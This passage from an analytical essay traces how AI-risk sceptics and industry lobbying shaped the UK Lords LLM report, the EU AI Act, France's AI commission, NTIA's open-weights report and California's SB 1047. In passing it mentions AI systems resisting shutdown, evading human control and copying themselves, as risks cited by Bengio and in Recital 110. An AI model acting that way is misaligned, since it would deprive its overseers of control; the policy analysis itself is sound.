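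LeCun, Marcus and Ng did not give evidence. Meta sent Rob Sherman, a policy executive, who spoke about how LLMs could help people with visual impairments. Stowell asked him and Microsoft's Owen Larter whether their companies could recall a model that proved unsafe. Sherman began by saying that it depended on the technology, according to PC Gamer, whose reporter thought both men had dodged the question. The question was especially awkward for Meta, because a company cannot retrieve every copy of a model that other people have downloaded.

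Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and OpenUK all sent written submissions. OpenUK submitted *Written evidence (LLM0115)* (2024) on behalf of British businesses that work with open technology. These groups supplied much of the committee's evidence on competition.

### Catastrophe and extinction

The committee used the definition of a catastrophe in the government's National Risk Register, which is an event that kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The peers concluded that LLMs were not likely to cause one within three years, though nobody could rule it out. They had in mind a terrorist group using a model to help make a biological weapon, more destructive hacking tools, or the failure of a model connected to the power or water supply.

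The sceptics contributed little to this estimate. The supporting footnote cites the Royal Academy of Engineering, the government's technology department, the panel that included Russell and Blunsom, and three firms building or financing frontier models (Microsoft, Google and OpenAI). The firms had a commercial reason to reassure legislators about their current products, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also warned throughout 2023 about the dangers of future models.

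On extinction the committee went beyond its three-year horizon. It judged that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and "highly likely not within the next decade". Before reaching this judgement it cited:

- Blunsom's and Russell's evidence;
- surveys in which some industry respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035, and others that thought it unlikely;
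- researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that present systems were "meaningfully different" from any that could threaten humanity;
- Larter's expectation that AI safety would mature.

None of the evidence the committee set out contained a forecast that extinction was highly likely not to happen within ten years. Blunsom gave no date, the Oxford researchers were describing current systems, and Russell had declined to promise even that the missing abilities were 20 years away. The peers inferred the forecast themselves. It may still have been reasonable, since human-level AI would not automatically lead to disaster and most people who fear extinction do not expect it within a decade. But the committee did not say what probability it meant by "highly likely". The phrase would arguably allow for a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and it would not be an overreaction to worry about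 a risk that large.

The forecast is also difficult to reconcile with other parts of the committee's work. In its chapter on trends, the committee allowed a realistic possibility of "unexpected game-changing capability leaps", which it thought hard to predict. It also accepted evidence from Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, that there were no agreed warning signs for an AI catastrophe, and called this an "intelligence blind spot". If the committee could not predict leaps and had no agreed warning signs, it should have been less confident about a decade than about three years. It did lower its confidence, from "almost certain" to "highly likely", but did not explain why that was enough.

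In its summary, the committee called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". The chapter itself ends more gently, with the hope that such concerns will decline. The claim that fears of extinction are overblown therefore reaches the third level of uptake, the committee's own view. Attribution to the sceptics is only moderate, because Blunsom and the Oxford researchers helped to support the claim but the committee also relied heavily on its time horizon and its own inference.

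The committee also thought that talk of extinction was distracting attention from more immediate matters. For this it cited Andreessen Horowitz, a company called Kairoi, and Arnav Joshi, a lawyer who appeared on a panel with publishers' representatives and a copyright scholar. This is thin support from people with no special knowledge of how likely extinction is, although they could fairly observe that ministers had limited time.

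The committee still recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, writing that it would be naive to rely on voluntary commitments. Under its proposals, the government could suspend a release or order a recall if a model posed a credible threat to the public. These proposals were closer to Marcus's programme for the Senate than to Ng's.

### Open models

The committee heard strong arguments for and against open models. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai described a "virtuous circle" in which more people experiment with the technology, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argued that openness improves transparency and lets a community make improvements. Google DeepMind said that anybody can get round the safeguards on an open model and that its spread cannot be reversed. Microsoft and Google said that they generally supported open technology but wanted more guardrails on powerful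 models. Both companies stood to gain from restrictions on free rivals, though this does not weaken DeepMind's point about irreversibility.

Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee that he would strongly favour open models if their abilities stayed at current levels, but he was worried about the next generation. This distinction is useful because evidence that the open models of 2023 were fairly harmless could not settle what to do about those of 2026.

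The peers favoured neither side. They asked the government not to stifle "low-risk" open models and judged that banning open models entirely would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. The Royal Academy of Engineering had pointed out that many models would be hosted abroad, beyond the reach of British regulators, which supports the view that a ban would probably be ineffective. The committee also found a credible security risk from the uncontrolled spread of very capable models and asked the AI Safety Institute to review whether some types should be published at all.

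The open-source groups' claims about competition thus reached the third level, but so did DeepMind's claims about proliferation. The week after publication, Stowell told OpenUK's conference that the government must not take sides, according to Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee*. OpenUK had argued that rules should be nuanced because open technologies differ as much as cars and lorries do. The committee also called for a "nuanced" approach, but the word is too common in parliamentary reports to show that it came from OpenUK.

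### Competition and regulatory capture

Witnesses' influence on the inquiry's report is clearest on competition. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a London company that released open models, told the first hearing that previous inaction had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". A few paragraphs after citing him, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended making "market competition an explicit policy objective". It kept most of his wording but dropped "open innovation", which would have committed the government to his company's position on open models.

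The sceptics and their allies also made most of the case that regulatory capture was a risk. The committee concluded that the risk was "real and growing". In its footnotes it cited Lawrence, who had warned of a "very serious danger", along with OpenUK, Andreessen Horowitz and the company NquiringMinds. Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting large AI firms set up a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative risks. The committee gave the risk of capture as a reason to recommend stronger safeguards inside government, including outside criticism of draft policies and checks on how new standards would affect competition. Uptake is at the fourth level, and attribution is strong.

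However, the peers had their own reasons to worry about private influence. Hogarth had invested in AI companies before he took charge of the taskforce. Ten days after Hogarth testified, Stowell wrote to the technology department's senior official about how the department was managing his conflicts of interest, and the letters continued into the following year. The committee commended Hogarth's public service and found no suggestion that his investments had affected policy, but it wanted such conflicts to be managed more transparently. It would probably have raised capture even if no venture-capital firm had written to it.

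The witnesses who warned of regulatory capture also had interests, since rules that spared start-ups would help Andreessen Horowitz's investments. The committee noted in general terms that some organisations might gain from emphasising risk and others from playing it down.

### The balance of government attention

The peers' most pointed criticism was that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The verb came from Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, who had told them that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute had complained that the agenda for the Bletchley summit reflected a narrow view shaped largely by big technology firms. The committee's own timeline showed that ministers had dissolved two advisory bodies with wider remits while building up the taskforce.

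Hall also thought AI safety was important. Her complaint was about skills, industrial adoption and support for disrupted workers. The committee's main argument was likewise economic. Draief had told the committee that people learn the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models, so a country without an AI industry would struggle to lead on safety. Critics of the government's priorities therefore influenced the recommendation to rebalance more than doubts about AGI did.

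The committee questioned the growing focus on making "AI systems safe" when the harder task was arguably to encourage innovation, and it cited Russell, among others, in a footnote. Russell had used those words, but in the passage that the committee quotes later, he was contrasting attempts to make AI systems safe after the fact with building safe AI systems in the first place. He was asking for more demanding safety work, so his words do not support the idea that safety was getting too much attention.

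Stowell's own summary at the launch was closer to the sceptics' language. According to Whittaker's *Large language models and generative AI*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, she warned against excessive caution over "far-off and improbable risks". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had written of "far-off, improbable risks" in October 2023, and the committee had quoted the phrase. The institute was accusing dominant firms of using distant dangers to distract policymakers from their market power, whereas Stowell was urging ministers not to miss an economic opportunity.

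### The government's reply

The government published its reply on 2 May 2024, and Stowell answered the same day. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, her letter again called for competition to be an "explicit policy objective", this time built into how officials design and review AI policy. The repeated request suggests that ministers had not given her a satisfactory commitment. She also called their work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating".

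Camrose had already moved some way towards the committee's position on the balance between safety and innovation before it reported. At the hearing on 28 November 2023 he acknowledged that the government's tone had swung between the two and said he hoped to give them equal emphasis in future. McLean told the peers that the government's work had stayed balanced whatever the rhetoric. Any softer language from ministers in 2024 could therefore have come from a decision they had made before reading the report, perhaps under pressure from the same critics.

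The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. Lord Vallance replied for the government, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Ministers were considering AI legislation, whereas the committee had advised in February that extensive legislation aimed only at LLMs would be premature. Stowell asked the government not to limit open-source development or shut out smaller firms, as Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* reported. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, praised the committee's thoroughness in the same debate but said he was deeply worried about how fast AI was developing.

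## France and the EU AI Act, 2023–2025

The European Union already had a draft AI Act while British ministers were still deciding whether to legislate. The first draft sorted AI systems by use, so software for screening job applicants would face stricter duties than a spam filter. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many uses. Lawmakers added those rules after generative AI had spread rapidly, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act. A law based on uses fits general-purpose models badly, an objection Senator Hirono had raised in Washington in May 2023.

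In June 2023 the European Parliament backed obligations for the developers of these models, which most people then called foundation models. Parliament still had to agree a final text with the member states' governments, so companies that disliked the obligations could lobby their own ministers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, reports that the large American firms began a major lobbying effort at that point. By its count, 78 per cent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests.

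### What the companies asked for

Mistral AI, a French LLM developer, started in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Little more than two months later, its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the European Commission's digital department. Over the summer it opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of its EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

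O's public case was economic. He argued that the Act could kill Mistral, and he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In lobbying papers that the campaign group LobbyControl obtained, the company asked the government to regulate the applications of AI models but not the models themselves.

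None of this depended on AGI being far away. A minister who expected it within five years might be especially keen for a European company to help build it. Aleph Alpha's request resembles the one Ng made to the Senate in December, which he supported with his doubts about extinction risk. But the EU's first draft had taken the same approach, and German officials could have agreed with Aleph Alpha simply because they preferred that draft.

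O's record suggests that his job influenced his position on regulation more than any view about AGI did. As a minister in 2022, he told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if European rules then differed from American ones. A year later he was opposing regulation on behalf of a company in which he held shares. This was only a partial reversal, because the obligations he opposed in 2023 did not exist when he spoke in New York. According to PYMNTS, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the French government that O and Mistral had influenced its position in an attempt to weaken the Act. She also complained about O's alleged conflicts of interest.

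French start-ups had access to the government. Stanislas Polu, the founder of the AI company Dust, attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron to which Mistral was also invited. He later wrote on Twitter that he had been able to say something one week and see the state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats the dinner as an influence on France's position on the Act, but Polu's remark does not identify the announcement, so it is better evidence of access than of any effect on policy.

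### The three-country paper

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy set out a joint position in a non-paper, an informal negotiating document. Journalists at Euractiv (2023) and Reuters saw copies. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to the Reuters story *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer Technology, 2023).

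France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" of AI through codes. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, companies of any size could choose whether to sign up, the rules would bind those that did, and there would be no sanctions at first. Developers would also have to produce model cards, which give information about a model. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) adds that the governments proposed the codes for an interim period, as an alternative to untested legal norms.

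The governments' reason, according to the text TechInformed quoted, was that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology itself. Like Ng, they assumed that a model could do little serious damage before somebody turned it into a product, which did not require a view on when AGI would arrive.

The claim that the risks lie in applications reached the fourth level of uptake, since the three governments gave it as a reason for their position. The evidence that Germany took the claim from Aleph Alpha is fairly strong. The company had asked for the same thing in writing, and Corporate Europe Observatory says that the German government took up its point. The main reason for caution is that the claim also resembles the first draft of the Act.

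On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure.

### What the final Act says

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, and the EU adopted the Act in June 2024. The EU amended the law in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which is meant to make the rules simpler to implement, but the 2024 text is the one that shows what the lobbying of 2023 achieved.

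The three governments failed to get their main demand. The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, among other duties (European Commission guidelines, 2025). It also creates a category of models with systemic risk, meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic.

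A company can challenge the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk itself. These provisions partly address the doubts that Ng and Altman had expressed in Washington about computation as a measure of danger, because the Act uses computation to decide which models to examine first, then allows evidence about capability to change their classification.

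The governments' claim about where risk lies also fared badly. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but do not impose duties. *Recital 110* of the Act states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and can arise throughout its life. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", along with models that copy themselves or train other models. EU legislators thus included in the law the kind of danger that Ng considered too speculative to guide policy, although they cautiously attributed the list to "international approaches" and did not adopt the ban on self-copying that Russell had proposed to the Senate.

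The companies won some concessions. Corporate Europe Observatory says most of the binding obligations in the Parliament's version, including checks on fundamental rights, disappeared, leaving transparency rules for models below the threshold. It also says GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold in March 2024. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, said a lot of work had led to significant improvements shortly before the end.

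Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two start-ups and the big American companies had captured the process, but this overstates their success, because they did not keep models out of the law. The law's heaviest duties did, for the time being, apply to an American competitor and not to Mistral. This advantage might not last, because Mistral would probably have to train a model above the threshold eventually to catch up with the leaders.

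### Doubts about AGI or protection for Mistral

Doubts about near-term AGI would have given France most reason to oppose the Act's compute threshold and its language about control, whereas a wish to protect Mistral would have given it most reason to oppose burdensome duties on every developer, however small. The threshold and the language about control matter most if advanced models may become dangerous in themselves. The final Act kept both but dropped many of the general duties, and Mistral's chief executive said he could live with it. This outcome fits a wish to protect Mistral better than it fits doubts about AGI, but it isn't conclusive evidence, because the text was a compromise that also reflects what the Parliament refused to give up.

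Protecting a national company cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Italy also signed the November paper. A few months later, the French government's AI commission cited a ranking of the most accurate foundation models. Only 3 of the 12 companies in it were European, 2 of them French and 1 German. Italy had none, and it may have been more worried about Europe as a whole falling behind the United States and China.

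In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and distribute Mistral's models. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The deal weakens the argument that lighter rules would keep European AI independent. It reveals less about why ministers had accepted that argument, since they may not have known about the talks.

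Scepticism probably still made the French position easier to hold, because a minister who believed Bengio's account of how AI systems might resist shutdown would have found it hard to sign a paper that attributed all the inherent risk to applications. But the public arguments and the result both suggest that the position's main purpose was economic.

### The French AI commission

In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a commission to help put France at the forefront of AI. Its chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist, and Anne Bouverot, the president of the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading French university. Its members included LeCun, Mensch, O and Luc Julia, a co-creator of Apple's Siri assistant and a prominent critic of AI hype. The chairs delivered the commission's report to Macron on 13 March 2024, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition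 pour la France »*. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on the same day.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) opens its first part with a chapter title about "dedemonizing" the technology. It says people should not be afraid of AI but should be vigilant. It rejects "horror scenarios" and states flatly that today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity. Most people who worried about extinction would have agreed with that claim, which was much easier to defend than one about the systems of 2034.

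The commission's treatment of future systems was weaker. It wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" threaten humanity's existence. This assumes that a system would have to outdo people at everything before it could threaten them all. Bengio's example of an AI that was good only at inventing viruses shows why this is wrong. The commission also seems to have confused two of the main documents. It described a statement that ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear conflict, but its footnote cited the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause.

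The commission wrote that existential threats were "still hypothetical and may never materialize", and so could not be the "alpha and omega" of French policy. It added that France should stay vigilant about them and be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks. The claim that extinction fears are overblown therefore reaches the fourth level of uptake as a reason to put other matters first. But the commission did not treat it as a reason to ignore the danger, and someone like Bourgon could have supported its call for evaluation.

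The commission was further from the sceptics on human-level AI than its tone suggests. It said France should prepare for AI that is smarter than people. It predicted that machines would overtake humans in more and more areas, and that by the end of the decade AI would probably be helping people continuously with every task at work and at home. But it called the idea of AGI much debated and far from universally accepted, and it expected machines to gain their superiority gradually, over an uncertain period.

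Gradual progress could lead to AGI either early or late. The commission gave little argument for gradual progress beyond the difficulty of the physical world, where self-driving cars kept falling behind schedule and robots still struggled with tasks that are simple for people. Like LeCun's dishwasher example, that difficulty has little bearing on systems that do only intellectual work.

The commission also doubted only some of the hype about AI. It thought there was probably a bubble in generative AI and expected some spectacular bankruptcies, but wanted France to keep investing after the bubble burst. It noted that factories had taken about twenty years to get productivity gains from electricity, but predicted a shorter delay for generative AI because it is easier to deploy. It estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to French GDP after ten years. It asked for €5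 billion of public money a year for five years, which would have been hard to justify if it had argued that AI would have little effect. It had some evidence for the benefits, including a study in which customer-service staff with an AI assistant became 14 per cent more productive in the first month, whereas a catastrophe that had not happened could not be studied in this way.

### Open models and marginal risk

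The commission supported open models more firmly than the House of Lords committee had the month before, judging that they posed no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Citing research by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, the commission argued that models made biological weapons no easier to produce than search engines did.

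The commission reported that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70 per cent and made it easier to create sexual or other images of people without their consent. But people could already download models that did these things, so the commission concluded that restricting the development of new ones would not reduce the risk.

That is a reasonable argument about harms that existing models make possible. But the commission, unlike Viscount Camrose before the Lords, did not distinguish current open models from the next generation.

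### Whether a seat is better evidence than testimony

LeCun had far more opportunity to influence policy in France, where he sat on the French Artificial Intelligence Commission for 23 plenary sessions over about six months, than in the United States, where he had a few minutes with senators. Whether he changed the commission's report is harder to tell, because its members gave the text their "general approval" and called it a "majority consensus", which doesn't show who proposed or objected to a given sentence. Fifteen rapporteurs also worked alongside the fifteen members, and the commission held hearings with 600 experts and stakeholders. Ben Brooks's influence on the Lords inquiry is easier to demonstrate, even though he was only a witness, because the peers reused his wording.

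Another problem is that Macron's government may have chosen LeCun because it already agreed with him. His opinions about extinction and open models were well known by September 2023. His seat would then be a result of the government's views as well as a possible cause of them.

The report's content is mixed evidence of who influenced it. Its support for open models and its dismissal of horror scenarios match LeCun's position. Its statement that generative models do not understand the meaning of words is close to his warning that fluent language makes them look more intelligent than they are. But the commission expected progress to come from combining machine learning with symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules. Marcus has long recommended that combination, while LeCun proposes building world models. The commission also wanted a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards,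 similar to the international agency Marcus proposed to the Senate.

Mensch's influence is just as hard to isolate. The commission recommended a €10 billion investment fund, more computing power in France and a tax credit for training models, all of which could help Mistral. But it also wanted to enforce transparency about training data, with rules as simple as possible, whereas Mensch had said that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets. His and LeCun's seats on the commission are therefore strong evidence that they were heard, but only moderate evidence that they changed its conclusions.

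### The Paris summit

The commission also thought that arguments based on existential risk had dominated the British AI summit of November 2023, where France had acknowledged the risks while emphasising the benefits. For the international AI summit that France was due to host, it proposed access to computing power for poorer countries, support for open AI, a study of AI's effects on work, and common safety standards. The standards were meant to protect users and build the trust that AI businesses need, and had more to do with reliable products than with keeping control of systems more capable than people.

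Bouverot then became Macron's special envoy for organising the summit, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). Her appointment is good evidence that the commission's ideas reached the organisers, but much weaker evidence of LeCun's influence, since many of those ideas concerned development, jobs and competition.

The AI Action Summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) opens by calling the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift", a description that people who think the technology is mostly hype would be unlikely to use. The statement covers only civil uses, as the earlier summits did, so the restriction is not a sign of French scepticism.

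The emphasis had changed since Bletchley. Business Standard reported that the summit focused on safety and security but called for urgent action on inequality and help for developing countries, and that its statement stressed the need for a more diverse AI ecosystem. France had a commercial reason to favour that last aim, because a more diverse market would have more room for companies such as Mistral. Poorer countries could support it too, even if they had no interest in Mistral and no opinion about AGI.

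Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed the Paris AI Action Summit statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* described the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, so at least one government saw no conflict between the new priorities and the old ones. Signing also did not commit anyone to the view that AGI was remote. The EU had signed, and by May 2025 the president of the European Commission was saying that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026.

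## Open model weights and California's SB 1047, 2024

The French commission had judged open models by what they could already do, but in 2024 American officials had to decide how to treat open models that nobody had built yet. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden had told the Commerce Department to report on models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of very large models to guard against catastrophes. Open-source advocates and investors opposed restrictions in both cases.

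### How to measure marginal risk

The advocates' most influential idea was that officials should ask how much danger openness adds, rather than how dangerous a model is. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined the added danger, or marginal risk, as the extent to which open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The 25 authors included Narayanan and many other academics, but also staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release or host open models.

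One of their examples was the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

1. Name the threat. Attackers use a model to find flaws automatically. They may be lone hackers, small groups or states, with very different resources.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers already had free tools that automate part of the search.
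3. List the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, run the same tools on their own software first, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The authors knew of no case in which criminals had successfully automated the search with an open model. The owner of a closed model can watch its users, but honest security staff also search for flaws, so criminals may be hard to pick out.
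5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. Researchers had used LLMs to extend a popular tool for testing software, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

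They concluded that the marginal risk was low in early 2024. For future models, the answer depends almost entirely on the assumptions in the last step, which the two sides disputed. Someone who expects much better models within three years could accept the first five steps and still want restrictions.

The method can also produce evidence against openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, then run it on a laptop or a phone, where nobody can enforce safeguards.

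The paper also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. It said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger. It advised policymakers to consider further intervention once researchers had reduced the uncertainty and shown the marginal risk to be significant. This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is reasonable when a government can reverse its mistakes but riskier for model weights, because they cannot be recalled once released.

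They acknowledged that the method cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh risks against benefits. In a footnote they set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios". Their low estimates are therefore no evidence against the fears Bengio and Bourgon had described to the Senate.

### What the advocates told the Commerce Department

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, wrote the report. The agency asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) quotes many of them in its endnotes, so the advocates' influence is unusually easy to trace.

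Meta asked the agency to compare open models with both earlier technologies and closed models, the two baselines that Kapoor and colleagues had used. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argued that debates about safety should focus on marginal risk. It added that open alternatives make it cheaper for customers to switch suppliers. However, it conceded that openness alone would not create a competitive market, because large companies have long profited from open-source work without reinvesting in the people who do it.

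Andreessen Horowitz argued that open models increase competition because they do not leave AI in the hands of a few "gatekeeper companies". The firm had money at stake. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), its submission to a later federal consultation, describes the firm as a leading investor in open-source AI developers.

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, drafted a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted the government to allow open weights even for frontier models. The RAND Corporation suggested structured access, in which a developer lets selected users work with a model without publishing its weights. RAND thought this could provide many of the benefits of open weights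 with less risk.

### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and added a baseline. A risk counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies or smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from open models people could already download.

Judging each new open model by the risk it adds to existing ones makes sense for a government that cannot recall old models, but it creates a problem if progress is gradual. If each model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release might add too little risk to justify a restriction, even though ten releases together add a great deal. NTIA partly anticipated this when it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

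NTIA found that current models gave no more help with biological or chemical weapons than information on the internet did, and noted that making such weapons also takes laboratory skill and equipment. It acknowledged that future models might be different. It found the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. Overall, it thought models were changing too fast for anyone to conclude whether open weights did more harm than good.

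The agency therefore found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave open models unrestricted for now, monitor them, and keep the option of restricting some of them later. Because the evidence was inconclusive, the recommendation depended on which policy NTIA treated as the default. It justified defaulting to openness partly on the grounds that a ban would stop researchers from gathering the missing evidence, and partly by citing a long American tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology.

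NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model. It proposed watching closed models, which usually gain new abilities first. Open models catch up after a delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". One commenter estimated this delay at about a year and a half and another at six months to a year, while Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. Within that time, officials would have to notice a dangerous ability, agree on a response and enforce it. NTIA also wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, so its recommendation depended on building that capacity.

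An appendix showed how monitoring might lead to action. Officials would track how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard it is to buy the materials. If somebody with a specialised master's degree could do it using materials sold without legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

The demand to judge open models by their marginal risk reached the fourth level of uptake, meaning that it was a reason for the decision. There is strong evidence that the advocates caused NTIA to use this method. The agency cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, the joint letter, and the comments of Meta and Mozilla. In *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, Mozilla welcomed the focus on marginal risk and wrote that the agency "has heard these concerns".

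The evidence of influence on the decision itself is weaker. Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also wanted officials to consider marginal risk, and NTIA, which valued wide access, might have declined to restrict open models anyway. It also rejected a hands-off policy, because that would leave the government less able to understand or respond to the risks.

The definition in Biden's order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but people were making fake sexual images with much smaller ones. A restriction using this definition would therefore have missed the models behind most of this harm, for which Kapoor and colleagues had found some of the clearest evidence.

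NTIA came closest to the sceptics' views about advanced AI in an endnote, where it called the evasion of human control, one of the dangers listed in Biden's order, "as-yet speculative". It explained that AI agents could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, and that it could not yet discuss the subject in depth. This is the third level of uptake, since NTIA stated the claim as its own. But it cited technical research on agents rather than Ng, LeCun or Marcus, so there is little reason to credit the three of them with the claim.

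### What SB 1047 required

Wiener's bill was much more demanding than anything NTIA recommended. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The operations threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, and the models on the market in 2024 were probably below it. The bill also covered modified versions of these models if the modification used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

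Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down completely (quoted in Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

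Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and comparable harm by an AI system acting with little human supervision. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily get elsewhere, so Wiener had accepted a simple version of the marginal-risk argument.

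According to California Compute, a website sympathetic to the bill, the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. In August Wiener weakened it, partly in response to requests from Anthropic. He replaced a proposed new regulatory agency with a smaller board and dropped the threat of criminal charges for developers who lied to the state about safety. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

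### "The danger is speculative"

LeCun made this objection most directly, writing on social media that the case for regulating AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a handful of think tanks. Ng also opposed the bill. He had already told the US Senate that he saw no plausible path to extinction.

However, the bill also covered harms far short of extinction. NotPetya, malicious software released in 2017, caused roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide without AI, 20 times the bill's $500 million threshold for cyberattacks. As Bengio had pointed out to the Senate, AI can do great damage without being AGI, so the sceptics needed to show that models could not contribute to much more ordinary disasters.

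### "The bill would harm open models and start-ups"

The other objections concerned the bill's side effects. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, raised several in *Fortune* in August. She argued that the duty to shut models down would discourage people from building on open ones, since a program they relied on could disappear. She also thought it unfair to hold the original developer responsible for what others did with a modified model, and feared that universities would lose access to the open models they used for research. She complained that the bill did nothing about harms such as bias and deepfakes, but she did not argue that the danger it addressed was imaginary.

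In his June newsletter, Ng again compared models with motors, adding that a motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use the motor in a guided bomb. He thought the bill, like the compute thresholds he had opposed in Washington, made the mistake of regulating a technology instead of its applications. LeCun agreed, and predicted that making developers liable for other people's misuse would stop them from developing the technology.

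Andreessen Horowitz objected mainly on behalf of start-ups. Its chief legal officer wrote to Wiener that the thresholds were arbitrary and would keep shifting, which would burden young companies. The firm had invested in World Labs, an AI start-up that Li co-founded, though she also had academic reasons for her position.

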